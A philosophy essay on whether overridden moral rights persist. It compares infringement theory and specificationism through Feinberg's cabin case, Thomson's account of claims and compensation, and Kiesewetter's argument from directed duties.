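# Do overridden rights persist? Specified rights, infringed rights and the duty to compensate

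## Rights, duties and the puzzle of the justified break-in

People ordinarily have moral rights against others taking their property, crossing their land or breaking promises to them, but most people believe that an emergency can make such acts permissible. Philosophers disagree about what happens to the right in such a case. Infringement theorists hold that the right persists but something weightier overrides it, and that the person who acted against it, though justified, may still owe the holder something. Specificationists hold that the right never covered such a case, so nobody acted against it.

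The two camps usually agree about what one may do in the emergency but disagree about how to describe it. Their disagreement bears on what should happen afterwards, especially whether the person who caused the loss must pay for it. The same question would come up if human entitlements had to give way to those of digital minds, meaning minds that run on a computer and have interests that matter morally.

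### The cabin

Much of the argument depends on one example from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977), a lecture in which the case is only a passing illustration. A hiker in high mountain country is caught in a life-threatening blizzard. He finds a cabin that plainly belongs to someone else, locked and boarded up for the winter. He smashes a window, climbs in and stays for three days until the storm ends, eating the owner's food and burning her wooden furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is surely justified in all of this, but has also infringed the owner's rights.

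Feinberg doesn't put a price on the damage, but suppose that a new window costs $300 and the furniture was worth $700, ignoring the food. The owner comes back in spring to a loss of $1,000. That loss can't be undone, so the only question is who bears it. If the hiker pays nothing, the owner bears all of it, though she did nothing and nobody asked her permission. If he pays in full, he loses $1,000 for doing something that hardly anyone thinks he should have avoided. Some later versions of the case are milder. In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford 2025), the hiker breaks a window but destroys nothing else, so his bill would be $300.

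The cabin owner's absence matters. In her 1977 paper *Some Ruminations on Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a child who will die without a drug that a stranger keeps in a locked box on his back porch. In one version, the stranger is out of town and unreachable. In the other, he answers the telephone and refuses permission. Breaking into the box looks more suspect in the second version, because the rescuers act against his wishes and not merely without his consent. The cabin case resembles the first version.

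It also matters that the hiker is justified and not merely excused. People have an excuse when they acted wrongly but do not deserve blame, as when someone breaks your box in a rage that you provoked. Thomson tentatively suggests that the difference is whether the person ought not to have acted, and it would be false to say that the hiker ought to have stayed out in the snow. Her own example shows justification more clearly, because rescuers who break a lock to save a stranger's child can deliberate calmly first, whereas a freezing man might also have an excuse.

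### Claim-rights and directed duties

The word "right" covers several relations, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished early in the twentieth century. The relevant one here is the claim-right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines it this way: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A liberty is weaker, because being at liberty to do something means only having no duty not to do it.

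The cabin owner is at liberty to sleep in the cabin, but if that were all she had, everyone else might be at liberty to sleep there too. She also has a claim-right that others keep out, and the matching duty falls on everybody, including a hiker who has never heard of her. Ownership also gives her the power to waive her claim, as when she lends a friend the key, or to transfer it by selling the cabin. A note on the door inviting travellers in would waive her claim against them, so their entry would raise no puzzle.

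The duty to keep out is a directed duty, which means that one owes it to a particular person and wrongs that person by breaching it without justification. The person owed a duty need not be the one who benefits from it. In *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, Kiesewetter (2023) gives an example in which Alan promises Carlos that he will help Belma move house. Belma benefits, but Alan owes the help to Carlos. Similarly, a friend who had hoped to borrow the cabin in spring loses something when the furniture burns, but the hiker's duty was to the owner.

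Many moral reasons have no such direction. A passing skier who could save the owner some trouble by sweeping her porch has a reason to do it, but ordinarily he does not owe it to her, and she could not complain if he skied on.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a duty its direction, that is, what makes it owed to one person rather than another. Margaret Gilbert, in *Rights and Demands* (2025), a reply to Frances Kamm, treats a duty to you as equivalent to your standing to demand the act. On that account, an owner who finds picnickers in her kitchen in July has the standing to demand that they leave, while a passer-by may think just as badly of them and still lack it.

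### Pro tanto considerations and overall verdicts

A pro tanto consideration counts for or against an act to some extent, but other considerations can outweigh it. An overall verdict comes from weighing everything relevant. Kiesewetter distinguishes the two by their roles in deliberation, where pro tanto considerations can only be premises but an overall verdict can be the conclusion. For example, the fact that the cabin belongs to someone else counts against breaking the window, and the fact that the hiker will otherwise die counts in favour. Neither fact alone settles whether he may break it, whereas an overall verdict such as "he may break it" or "that would be wrong" settles the question.

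The dispute about rights is largely about whether a claim-right is a pro tanto consideration or carries an overall verdict on whether an act is permissible. Saying that the owner had a right against the break-in and that the break-in was permissible is consistent on the first view but contradictory on the second.

A pro tanto right can still be strong. On Kiesewetter's account, the reason to respect someone's property defeats certain competing reasons, however weighty they are. The pleasure of eating lunch indoors on a fine day does not justify breaking into the cabin, and the prospect of a second, equally pleasant lunch brings the hiker no closer to a justification. The need to save his life is a different kind of reason, which the right does not defeat in this way.

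A pro tanto right differs from a prima facie right. In this debate, a prima facie right is a consideration that becomes a full right only if nothing defeats it. If the owner's right is prima facie, then during the blizzard she has a consideration in her favor but no full right against the hiker. If it is pro tanto, she still has a full right, even though it is overridden.

### Infringing and violating

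The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from Thomson's lecture *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977). Suppose a man has a right not to be punched in the nose. Anyone who punches him infringes that right, and also violates it if the punch is wrong. Every violation is therefore an infringement, but it is an open question whether every infringement is a violation. Thomson believes that some are not, mainly because of what the person who infringes the right owes afterwards. A right is overridden when another consideration makes it permissible to infringe it.

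A specificationist can accept both definitions and still deny that rights are ever overridden. On this view, the two words differ in meaning but apply to the same acts.

Writers in this debate use "absolute" in two senses. For Thomson, rights are absolute if every infringement of a right is a violation. Feinberg calls a right absolute if its holder keeps it, as a ground of other people's duties, in all possible circumstances. If the cabin owner keeps the right during the blizzard although the hiker justifiably infringes it, the right is not absolute in Thomson's sense. It may still be absolute in Feinberg's, since the owner never lost it.

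### The four propositions

In 1995 Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, turned the cabin case into a logical puzzle. Each of the following looks true:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty to stay out unless she lets them in.
3. So nobody else may enter unless she lets them in.
4. But the hiker may enter, although she has not let him in.

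These claims cannot all be true. Claim (3) applies to the hiker, so it implies that he may not enter, but (4) implies that he may. Since (3) rests on (2), and (2) on (1), we can resolve the conflict in four ways: reject (1), deny that (2) follows from (1), deny that (3) follows from (2), or reject (4).

| View | What its defenders reject | The owner's right during the blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Specificationism | (1), as worded | A narrower right, which does not cover this entry |
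| Prima facie view | The step from (2) to (3) | Defeated before it becomes a full right |
| Infringement theory | The step from (2) to (3), or the step from (1) to (2) | A full right, overridden but still standing |
| Denial that the hiker may enter | (4) | A full right, which settles the matter against him |

Hardly anyone rejects (4), and Shafer-Landau would do so only as a last resort. He cites even Robert Nozick, the libertarian who treated rights as constraints on how people may pursue their goals, as allowing rights to be suspended in a moral catastrophe. Thomson reads the same passage as leaving the question open. Shafer-Landau instead rejects (1) in favour of a right with an exception for certain emergencies. Spafford notes that other specificationists reach the same result by making the existence of the owner's claim depend on whether the hiker's survival is at stake.

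It is less obvious which step infringement theorists should block. Shafer-Landau complained that they had never said whether they meant to give up (2) or (3). Feinberg, however, had written that if one may justifiably infringe a right, then one may on occasion justifiably fail to discharge one's duty, which keeps (2) and blocks the step to (3). Shafer-Landau argues that a permissible breach of duty makes no sense, because having a full duty not to do something just is being forbidden to do it. If that is what "duty" means, (3) does follow from (2), and infringement theorists must deny that the owner's right gives other people a duty.

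Kiesewetter replies that "duty" can mean either a directed duty, which other considerations may outweigh, or an overall moral requirement. If it has the first sense throughout, (2) follows from (1) but (3) does not follow from (2). If it has the second, (3) follows from (2), but an infringement theorist has no reason to accept that (2) follows from (1). If both senses are legitimate, the argument gets from (1) to (3) only by switching between them. The reply therefore depends largely on whether there are directed duties that persist when outweighed, which the puzzle alone does not show.

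"Generalism" has two largely unrelated meanings in ethics. Liberto (2014), in *The Moral Specification of Rights*, contrasts specificationism with "Moral Generalism about rights", the view that rights have broad contents without all their exceptions built in. Elsewhere in ethics, generalism is the view that there are general moral principles, which particularists deny. Someone who believes in general moral principles could reject generalism about rights and accept the specified right that Shafer-Landau first defends, since it has only a few exceptions, each of a kind that can recur in many cases.

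### What is left over

Once the hiker is safely down, even people who think he acted exactly as he should have tend to think that he should still respond to the owner in some way. Philosophers call what is still owed or fitting after a justified act a moral remainder, or sometimes a moral residue. Feinberg mentions gratitude to the owner, regret for the damage and compensation. Shafer-Landau, reporting an objection by the philosopher Phillip Montague, adds explanation and apology.

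If apologising means admitting to having done wrong, the hiker has nothing to apologise for. Kiesewetter thinks that he can still have reason to say he is sorry, and that in doing so he expresses a special kind of regret. Anyone who hears about the burnt furniture can regret that it burned, but only the hiker can regret not doing what he owed to the owner. This description assumes that he owed it to her during the storm, which a specificationist would deny.

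Compensation gets most of the attention, partly because the other remainders are easier to explain without any right. One can be grateful for a gift, regret bad luck, or explain oneself out of courtesy. A debt seems different because the hiker, rather than mountaineers in general, owes this particular owner a definite sum, whether the whole $1,000 or part of it. Feinberg compares the debt to repaying a loan, distinguishes it from sympathy and charity, and concludes that the hiker could hardly owe it unless he had infringed a right. Thomson goes further about a similar case, in which someone breaks into a stranger's freezer and takes a steak to save a starving child. She says that the taker's owing compensation shows "conclusively" that the owner had a right against the taking. Shafer-Landau grants, for the sake of argument, that the hiker must pay, but denies that anything follows about whether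 the owner had a right to keep him out.

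## The view that overridden rights persist

In her 1977 lecture, Thomson considers someone who takes a steak from another person's freezer to feed a starving child. She concludes from the compensation owed to the owner that he had a right to the steak. Critics dispute this inference, but the infringement theory need not rest on it. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) sets out everything she thinks a right requires of other people, and compensation is only one part. Kiesewetter argues from the kind of reason that goes with a right, and thinks his argument would hold even if nobody owed compensation for a justified act.

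### What a claim demands of other people

Thomson calls claim-rights "claims" and thinks of a claim as a constraint on somebody else's behaviour. If the owner of the freezer has a claim against you that you leave his steak alone, that constrains what you may do, and she sees no good reason to think the claim is anything more than the constraint.

Thomson rejects the simplest account of what the constraint includes, on which you ought to leave the steak alone whatever the circumstances. She also rejects the reverse idea, that whenever you ought to do something for someone, he has a claim that you do it. If Alfred's pencil breaks during a lecture and Bert has plenty to spare, Bert ought to lend him one, but Alfred has no claim to it.

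On her account, you ought to do what the other person has a claim to, other things being equal. If you will have to infringe the claim, you ought to seek a release beforehand if you can. If you could not get a release, you ought to compensate for the loss afterwards, again only if other things are equal.

The duty to seek a release gets less attention than the duty to compensate, but it may be better evidence that overridden rights persist. Thomson imagines a manufacturer who has contracted to deliver 100 widgets on Friday to each of two companies. Through no fault of his own, he can make only 100. Without the widgets, the first company will lose $1,000 and the second $800. He has to warn both companies, so that they can limit their losses, and try to buy a release from one of them. Neither has to release him for free. If only the company he ought to supply has a claim, it is hard to see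 why he should bargain with the other, which would have nothing to release him from.

A specificationist could try to write the duty to ask into the right. The owner's right to his steak would then have an exception for emergencies only when there is no time to ask, so it would not cover a taker who could have knocked on the door. This works less well for the widgets. If the manufacturer asks both companies and both refuse, he will still have to let one of them down and then do something about its loss.

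Property works in much the same way. In another of Thomson's cases, a man's child falls seriously ill, and the shortest way to the hospital crosses a corner of someone else's land. If the corner is a meadow and he will do no damage, he may cross without asking, though he would do well to tell the owner later. If he has to go through plantings on which the owner's livelihood depends, he may still cross, but he should ask first if there is time, and otherwise he should bear at least some of the loss. His need makes it permissible to cross, but it does not by itself explain why the owner should bear the whole loss.

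Thomson's view of who should pay is more flexible than the 1977 lecture might suggest. She thinks if the sick child belongs to some third person, the landowner should perhaps contribute too, although the driver cannot make other people pay the full cost of his altruism. By that reasoning, someone who takes a $20 steak for a child unrelated to him might owe the owner only part of the $20. It can also matter who could absorb the loss more easily and whether there is insurance.

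Thomson thinks we would make too much of paying if we treated the cabin owner's claim as a single, more complicated one: that people either keep out, get her permission, or pay for what they damage. On that view, a hiker who breaks in and pays has given her everything she had a claim to. But a walker who smashes the window on a fine day and leaves $300 on the table has not done enough, because he should have stayed out.

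According to Thomson, an owner can keep her claim without being entitled to enforce it. Suppose that a neighbour is about to smash the plastic flamingo on your lawn with a sledgehammer, and that you can stop him only by shooting him in the foot. You have a claim that he not smash it, and he has no justification, but you still may not shoot him. You have to let him smash it and sue him later. Whether you may prevent someone from infringing a claim depends on the means you would have to use and on what would happen if you succeeded. If the cabin owner turned up during the blizzard, she would not be allowed to push the hiker back out into the snow, because he would die, but this doesn't show that her claim has gone.

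It also does not follow that the hiker wrongs the holder of the right. Thomson says that one person wrongs another only if he violates a claim, and the hiker merely infringes one. Kiesewetter points out that an infringement theorist must deny either that every infringement wrongs the holder of the right or that wronging someone always means acting wrongly. Thomson's use of "wrongs" commits her to denying the first.

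### What makes one claim more stringent than another

Some claims are harder to override than others, and Thomson calls these more stringent. According to her Aggravation Principle, the worse it would be for the holder if the other person did not do what the claim requires, the more stringent the claim. She compares different people's claims in the same way.

It follows that the source of a claim does not affect its stringency. A claim that comes from a promise is no more and no less stringent, for that reason, than one that comes from owning land. The type of act does not determine stringency either. For most people, a kick in the shin means brief pain and a bruise, so the claim against being kicked is weak. But if someone has a disease that makes a kick in the shin fatal, Thomson thinks that his claim not to be kicked is at least as stringent as his claim not to be killed.

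Thomson admits that it is tempting to say instead that this man has two claims, a weak one against being kicked and a strong one against being killed, and that the kick infringes both. She replies that some acts are such grave wrongs because of what one does to the victim by means of them. Cutting off someone's legs is far worse than shaving off his beard without permission, because beards grow back and the loss of legs cripples a person for good.

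She even thinks that anyone who has a claim against an outcome also has a claim against any act that would produce it. Ordinarily nobody has a claim that you not press your own doorbell. But if someone has wired Nicholas to it so that pressing it would kill him, Nicholas has a very stringent claim that you not press it.

In the cabin case, the stringency of the owner's claim therefore depends on how bad the break-in is for her, not on how severe the storm is. We supposed that she lost $1,000. If the hiker had burned the tools she needs for her work, her claim would have been more stringent, because the loss would have been worse for her.

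On Thomson's account in *The Realm of Rights*, the hiker's emergency changes how much someone can gain by infringing the owner's claim, but not the stringency of that claim. Accounts of the theory sometimes get this wrong. In *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, for example, Soriano defends Thomson against Shafer-Landau but describes her as reducing the stringency of the owner's property right to make room for the hiker's right to life.

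The hiker doesn't need a competing right either, since Thomson denies that people have a claim to be saved. She imagines a surgeon with five dying patients, all of whom he could save by cutting up a healthy young man and distributing his organs. The young man has refused. One of the five, Bert, needs only a kidney. Suppose that Bert has a claim that the surgeon save him. Dying is much worse than losing one kidney, so Bert's claim must be more stringent than the young man's claim to keep both of his, and the surgeon would be permitted to take one by force. He plainly may not, so Bert has no such claim. Someone who can easily save another person's life may still be gravely at fault for not doing so, but Thomson sees no need to explain this with a claim.

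Kiesewetter disagrees with her about this, though he agrees that rights can be overridden. He assumes that when a rescuer can save either of two groups but not both, everyone in both groups has a pro tanto right to be saved. So infringement theorists can disagree about whether the hiker has a right or only an urgent need, while agreeing that the owner's right persists.

### When a gain is large enough

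Thomson starts from what she calls the Tradeoff Idea, which holds that you may infringe a claim if and only if doing so would be sufficiently better for the people who gain than respecting the claim would be for its holder. Taking the food from the freezer is therefore permissible, because it saves the starving child's life and the owner loses only a dinner.

The more stringent a claim is, the larger the gain needed to justify infringing it. Thomson thinks that you may kick a man in the shin, leaving him with a bruise, if that will save four lives. The surgeon may not cut up the young man to save five others, even though this would also save four lives on balance. The gain is the same in both cases, but the young man's claim is much more stringent.

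She still calls the Tradeoff Idea "grossly oversimple", partly because it ignores the circumstances of the person who has to act. If your brakes fail and you must drive into either Lewis or Michael, you may toss a coin and infringe a very stringent claim, even though nobody gains on balance. Other people's claims can also rule out an infringement that looks justified. Suppose that kicking a man in the shin would save five people but also knock a bystander off a cliff. The gain would override the first man's claim, but not the bystander's. And you may not infringe even a weak claim if you could produce the same good without infringing any, so someone with bread in his own kitchen may not take the stranger's steak.

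How the gain is spread also matters. Thomson thinks the taker could not justify himself by cutting the steak into tiny pieces and giving a very large number of well-fed people a moment's pleasure, because small gains to many people never add up to a justification. Her High-Threshold Thesis requires that at least one person's gain be large enough to justify the infringement by itself.

If the numbers do not count, then since you may not kill someone to save one other person, you may not kill him to save a billion either. Thomson accepts this, and thinks the same holds for claims against blinding and maiming. She knows that many readers will disagree, so she rests none of her later arguments on the thesis. Those who reject it still need some limit on adding up harms across people, since no view permits killing a person to spare billions of people a minor headache.

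The last correction concerns risk. Suppose that the taker runs home with the steak and the child dies anyway. Nobody has gained, but it seems wrong to conclude that he should not have taken it. Thomson therefore counts what she calls advantage, which is the increase in the probability of a good multiplied by the value of that good. If the steak raised the child's chance of survival from 10 to 90 per cent, the advantage was 80 per cent of the value of surviving, and that can justify the taking whether or not the child survives.

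On Thomson's final account, which combines these corrections, an agent may infringe a claim if and only if doing so would produce a large enough and suitably distributed benefit, setting aside other people's claims and any alternatives the agent has. How large the benefit must be and how it must be distributed depend entirely on how bad the infringement would be for the claim's holder.

She does not say how large a gain is large enough, and doubts that a theory of rights could supply a general formula. So one cannot use the account to determine whether someone may destroy $50,000 worth of another person's vines to save a stranger's finger. But specificationists have no advantage here, because they would need the same information to decide whether the owner's right has an exception for saving a finger.

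Harmless trespass is a more serious problem. If the stringency of a claim depends on how bad its infringement is for the holder, a claim against harmless use should have almost no weight. Suppose that on a fine day a hiker finds the cabin unlocked, eats his own sandwiches at the owner's table and leaves no trace. The account seems to imply that a little pleasure is enough to justify him. Thomson allows that things can be bad for people who never find out about them, so she could reply that the unauthorised use may itself be bad for the owner. She also warns that her principles about stringency will need qualification. But most people would think that the hiker's pleasure is the wrong kind of reason for using someone else's cabin, and they would not reach that verdict by comparing his pleasure with some small harm to the owner.

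### Kiesewetter's argument

Kiesewetter bases his argument on such differences between reasons. Alan has promised Belma to help her move house. Her neighbour Daria has promised nothing, but she can see that Belma could use help and would be less stressed with it. Both have a moral reason to help.

Only Alan owes Belma his help. If he fails to turn up, he has reason to apologise and make up for it, perhaps by helping on another day, whereas Daria has nothing to make up for. Alan's reason to help is also what Kiesewetter calls peremptory, meaning that he is morally required to help unless he has a strong enough reason not to. Daria's reason to help is not peremptory, so she may stay at home even if she has little else to do. It would be good of her to help, but morality does not require it.

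Alan's reason is also pre-emptive. Like the reason to respect someone's property, it defeats certain rival reasons however weighty they are. If someone offers Alan a theatre ticket for the same afternoon, he won't weigh the play against his promise if he is conscientious. But Daria may weigh the play against Belma's stress and go to the theatre.

These four features make up what Kiesewetter calls directed deontic structure. Alan's reason has two more, since he took it on voluntarily and Belma can cancel it by releasing him, but a reason can have the structure without them. For example, nobody voluntarily takes on the reason not to injure other people, yet it has the four features. So does the reason not to use other people's property without permission. That reason better explains the case of the hiker with the sandwiches, because it defeats his pleasure whether or not his visit would leave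 the owner worse off.

Then, on the day of the move, Alan's child falls ill, and he cannot reach Belma. He should stay with the child. Kiesewetter argues that Alan's reason to help Belma still has all its features. He can still owe her the help, just as you can owe a friend money even when you ought to spend it on food for your hungry child. If Belma hears about the illness, she can release him, which cancels a reason that still had some weight. If she doesn't hear and has to pay for other help, he has a special reason to contribute. And if the child had been well, he would have had to go, however many people he could have done a favour by staying away.

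The argument from here has five steps:

1. Some moral reasons have a distinctive structure that is characteristic of rights.
2. The best explanation is that these reasons correspond to rights.
3. So wherever there is a reason with this structure, there is a right.
4. But such reasons keep their structure even when one may, or must, act against them.
5. So one sometimes may, or must, act against a right.

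The explanation in the second step could be that Belma's right gives Alan his reason, that the reason is what her right consists in, or that the two are the same thing. Kiesewetter does not choose between these views, because on each of them Alan has the reason only if Belma has the right.

### Could there be such reasons without rights?

A critic might first deny that Alan's promise still gives him a reason to help Belma move once his child is ill. Some considerations remove a reason, as when Belma decides not to move and Alan no longer has any reason to turn up with boxes. Perhaps a strong enough competing reason removes the reason created by a promise in the same way.

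Kiesewetter responds with a case in which a different reason competes with the promise. An old friend of Alan's is in town for one day, and Alan can see him only by breaking his promise to Belma. His reason to see the friend is slightly stronger than his reason to keep the promise. Then Alan learns that another friend, equally important to him, will be helping with the move. Now he should help Belma. He would see a friend either way, so the promise seems to tip the balance. It could not do that if the first friend's visit had already deprived it of all force.

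A critic who accepts this can still deny that the reason corresponds to a right, since features characteristic of rights may not be enough to make one. The critic might say that they amount only to a "claim", and that a right is a claim that nothing defeats, much as on the prima facie view. Kiesewetter thinks this is his own view in different words, and he seems to be right. The critic concedes that during the blizzard the cabin owner still has something that holds against the hiker in particular, that she could waive, and that gives the hiker reason to make amends. Thomson responds similarly to people who would rather call her rights prima facie rights. She invites them to pencil in "pf" wherever she writes "rights".

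Other critics disagree about more than vocabulary. The philosopher Jay Wallace treats the link between a right and a duty as basic, and holds that acting against a right is always impermissible. Kiesewetter replies that Wallace must either deny that outweighed reasons have this structure or leave unexplained why they so closely resemble rights.

Specificationists do better to question how much the fourth step shows. Two of the four features are conditional. Calling Alan's reason peremptory means that he would have to help if nothing strong enough stood in the way, and calling it pre-emptive means partly that favours and theatre tickets could not stand in the way. Both statements remain true while his child is ill. But they would also be true if Belma's right had always been a right to his help unless his child fell ill, because that right also requires him to help whenever the child is well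 and has no exception for the theatre. So the survival of these two features is not evidence for either side.

More therefore depends on whether Alan still owes Belma his help. The evidence that he does is less clear than it looks, because when she releases him, she may be cancelling only what he would otherwise have to do to make it up to her. Similarly, if the cabin owner reached the hiker by radio and told him to burn whatever he liked, she would certainly be releasing him from having to pay for it. The two sides disagree about whether she would also be lifting a duty to keep out that had been in force until then.

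The case of the two friends is harder for specificationists to explain. They can reach the right verdict by saying that Belma's right has an exception for rare reunions, and that the exception lapses if Alan would see an equally important friend at her house. But the exception cannot cover every reunion, or a promise would give way to any old acquaintance passing through. Deciding how much a reunion must matter for the exception to apply seems to require weighing it against the promise, so the promise must have some weight even in the cases that the exception covers. If specificationists instead say only that the right lapses whenever Alan may break his promise, they face Thomson's objection that rights specified in this way explain nothing.

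## The view that rights contain their own exceptions

Specificationists agree that the hiker may break in because the owner's right never ruled out a break-in like his. But they describe that right differently, and an objection that is serious for one description can be harmless to another. For example, Thomson's objection that specified rights explain nothing is serious for specificationists who want rights to explain why acts are permissible, but not for those who don't.

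### Three descriptions of the owner's right

Shafer-Landau puts the exceptions into the content of the right. On his view, people have a right not to be killed except in circumstances A, B, C and so on, rather than an unqualified right not to be killed. He calls the part that states those circumstances an exceptive clause. If the hiker may enter without permission, then on this view the owner's right has an exceptive clause for emergencies like the hiker's.

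Christopher Heath Wellman (not Carl Wellman, who also wrote about rights) reaches the same conclusion in a different way. In *On Conflicts between Rights* (1995), he argues that whether a right exists, and not only what it covers, depends on the circumstances.

Oberdiek (2010), in *Specifying Constitutional Rights*, treats a right as a conclusion of moral argument. On his view, we can say what right anyone has only after we consider everything that bears on whether an act is permissible. Until then, he thinks, even a familiar right such as free expression is indeterminate, because it may protect a kind of speech in one setting and not in another.

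The cabin owner's right therefore comes out differently on each view:

- Shafer-Landau: the owner has a right that nobody enter without her permission, except someone who would otherwise die in a storm.
- Wellman: as long as the person at the door does not need the cabin to survive, the owner has a right that he not enter without her permission.
- Oberdiek: the owner has a right that nobody enter unjustly, and after considering the storm, the damage and everything else, we conclude that she has no right against this entry.

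Shafer-Landau's version puts the condition at the end of the sentence and Wellman's puts it at the beginning, which changes what right the owner has during the storm. On Shafer-Landau's version, she has exactly the same right in July and during the storm, and the weather only affects who falls under the exception. On Wellman's, the storm deprives her of a right against the hiker, though she keeps her right against a burglar who has a warm hut of his own next door. Wellman's view is therefore close to the prima facie view, which also makes her full right depend on the storm but adds that she still has a lesser kind of right.

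### Factual and moral specification

In her 1976 lecture, Thomson imagines a man, Aggressor, driving a tank at another, Victim, in open country with nowhere to hide. Victim has an anti-tank gun. Most people think Victim may fire it, although Aggressor is a human being and presumably has a right not to be killed. Perhaps, then, Aggressor's right is narrower than a right not to be killed. Thomson distinguishes two ways of narrowing it.

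Moral specification limits a right with a moral word, so people have only a right not to be killed wrongly or unjustly. Factual specification describes the excluded cases without moral words. On this account, you have a right not to be killed if you are not trying to kill someone who has every reason to believe that he can save his life only by killing you. Thomson used to accept moral specification, and Oberdiek finds the best-known statement of it in her 1971 essay *A Defense of Abortion*.

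A factual specification of the cabin owner's right might be "that nobody enter without permission, except in a blizzard". This exception is too broad because it covers a man whose own heated cabin is ten metres away, and too narrow because it doesn't cover a walker with a snakebite who needs the medicine on the owner's shelf. We could change the exception to "except when someone will die without something in the cabin that he cannot get elsewhere", but that would work only until someone thought of another counterexample.

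A right "that nobody enter unjustly" never needs revising. But the owner and the hiker can't use it to find out whether the hiker may enter, because they would first have to know whether entering would be unjust. Many clauses that sound factual partly share this defect. In "except in a serious emergency", for example, "serious" probably means serious enough to justify the entry.

Some legal documents qualify rights in moral terms. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, for example, guarantees its rights subject only to limits that "can be demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". On what Oberdiek describes as the received approach, a court first asks whether a law restricts, for instance, expression, and then whether the restriction is justified. The legal theorist Grégoire Webber, whose book Oberdiek is reviewing, thinks that the limits help to define the right, so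 a justified law does not infringe it. A court could uphold a ban on handing out leaflets in a hospital ward under either approach. The approaches differ on whether the person with the leaflets had a right to hand them out, much as philosophers disagree about the cabin.

### The argument from duty

Shafer-Landau's main argument for specificationism also underlies his puzzle about the cabin. A full right gives other people a full duty, and someone with a full duty to keep out is forbidden to enter. Since the hiker is not forbidden to enter, the owner has no full right that the hiker keep out.

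Shafer-Landau argues that rights are linked to duties because rights are protections, and they would not protect anyone if other people had no duty to respect them. When an act looks like a permissible breach of duty, he thinks we should deny either that the act is justified or that there was a full duty.

On this account, rights differ from most other moral considerations because it is never permissible to infringe them, while it is sometimes permissible to fall short of an ideal or fail to show a virtue. Shafer-Landau denies that rights are all that matter, though specificationists can sound as if they think so. He points out that someone can be terribly stingy while doing only what she has a right to do. An owner who will not lend her snow shovel to a neighbour may be an example.

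Kiesewetter replies that the argument switches between two senses of "duty", a directed duty and an overall requirement. If he is right, the argument leaves open whether the owner has a right that merely counts against entry.

Restricting the argument to "full" duties doesn't help. If a full duty is one that nothing outweighs, infringement theorists agree that the hiker doesn't have one. They only deny that a real right must come with such a duty. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter either. Someone can naturally say, "I had a duty to be at the meeting, but I had to take my son to hospital." A specificationist can reply that he is speaking loosely about a duty he would otherwise have had.

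A right can protect people without being impossible to override. If only a threat to someone's life could justify breaking into the cabin, the owner would have good protection against picnickers and burglars. A specified right would not protect her furniture any better in the blizzard, because the hiker may burn it on either view. Shafer-Landau suggests that inviolable rights strengthen people's claims and may help them to respect themselves. But specificationists make the right inviolable by excluding the cases in which it would otherwise have been overridden.

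Oberdiek has a related argument that does not depend on the meaning of "duty". He thinks the duties our rights actually impose are what ultimately matter, and we cannot learn what they are from a right that might still be overridden. Such a right is only an intermediate conclusion. This is true, but it does not follow that only a final conclusion should be called a right. A traveller who wants to know whether he may enter needs a final answer, but the owner may also want to know whether he owed her anything when he entered.

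### Whether anyone could list the exceptions

Shafer-Landau concedes that nobody has yet written out even one right in full. According to Feinberg, a full statement of the right to life would have to define "human being" and "killing", and set out exceptions for war, capital punishment and self-defence. It would also need rules for conflicts in which not everyone can keep the right, and similar detail about the right to be rescued. He expected the statement to be at least as long as a book.

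Thomson makes the point by adding one case at a time. She thinks that Victim may fire at the tank even if its driver is hallucinating and believes that he is defending his family. An exception for villains would not cover him. Victim may presumably also fire if a villain has strapped a baby to the front of the tank, though the shot will kill the baby. The exceptions must therefore also cover innocent people who happen to shield an attacker. In the trolley problem, which she takes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, they must cover a man who is neither attacking anyone nor shielding an attacker. She asks whether anyone knows what right we are supposed to have left.

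Feinberg thinks disagreement is a worse problem than length. Nearly everyone who believes in human rights believes in a right to life, but a full statement of that right, even the correct one, would divide them into "a hundred quarreling sects". They would still agree about a few specified rights, such as the right not to be shot in the back of the head by someone who wants your money for luxuries. Apart from such cases, a specificationist could say that our rights are absolute but could not say which rights they are without wide disagreement.

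Shafer-Landau admits most of this but denies that it matters. Perhaps new circumstances will always force people to reconsider a right's exceptions, so that nobody could ever know everything it covers. But nobody has shown that a right can exist only if someone could know all of its content. Partial knowledge is also usually enough. The owner and the hiker need to know whether her right covers this storm, and they can know that without a view about every other emergency.

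That seems right as far as it goes, but Shafer-Landau also considers a harder version of the objection, which assumes that nothing can be true if nobody could ever know it. On that assumption, a right with an endless list of exceptions might have no definite content. He replies that specificationists could then give up general rights and say that people have a very large number of particular ones. The cabin's owner would have a right that these four picnickers stay out on Saturday afternoon, another that this burglar stay out on Sunday night, and none against the hiker. Each of these rights would have definite content, but there would be no general right to the cabin from which to derive them. Shafer-Landau concedes that this option may not be very attractive.

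Infringement theorists know no more about hard cases, since Thomson gives no formula for how large a gain must be to justify infringing a right. They can say which right the owner has, but not exactly when it may be overridden.

Feinberg also needs some exceptions himself. He thinks that if you blow up a tank in self-defence, you owe the attacker's heirs nothing, and he suggests that the attacker's right to life may not have extended that far. But if an innocent child is tied to the front of the tank, he thinks that the shot infringes her right and that you would have a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with her parents. If even one person's right to life has an exception for attacking others, somebody has to say who counts as an attacker and what counts as attacking. This is the same kind of work as specifying a full list of exceptions, though there is less of it.

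The worry about quarrelling sects still needs an answer, because people use rights to reach agreement as well as to describe the moral truth. Oberdiek takes this point from Joseph Raz, who pointed out that people with very different ultimate values can share a culture if they agree on certain rights. Oberdiek thinks this matters more for constitutional rights than for moral ones, because a constitution that ignored what most people believe could not be legitimate, whereas what morality requires does not depend on their beliefs. He accepts that even in morality general rights are useful "placeholders", which save people from starting every argument from scratch.

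Oberdiek doubts, however, that agreement about general rights survives when people need it. Suppose that two people believe in free expression, one because it helps us to discover the truth and the other because it is part of running one's own life. They will agree about most cases. When those values support different answers, they will have to argue about the values, and their shared belief in free expression will not help. Oberdiek draws on the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, who thinks such people often turn out never to have agreed.

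This argument is persuasive about hard cases but proves less than it seems to. Most people who come across a locked cabin are not in a blizzard, and their agreement that it belongs to someone else is enough to keep them out. A right that people agree about only in ordinary cases is still worth having. Specificationists can say this too, if they treat the short, general statement of the right as an approximation.

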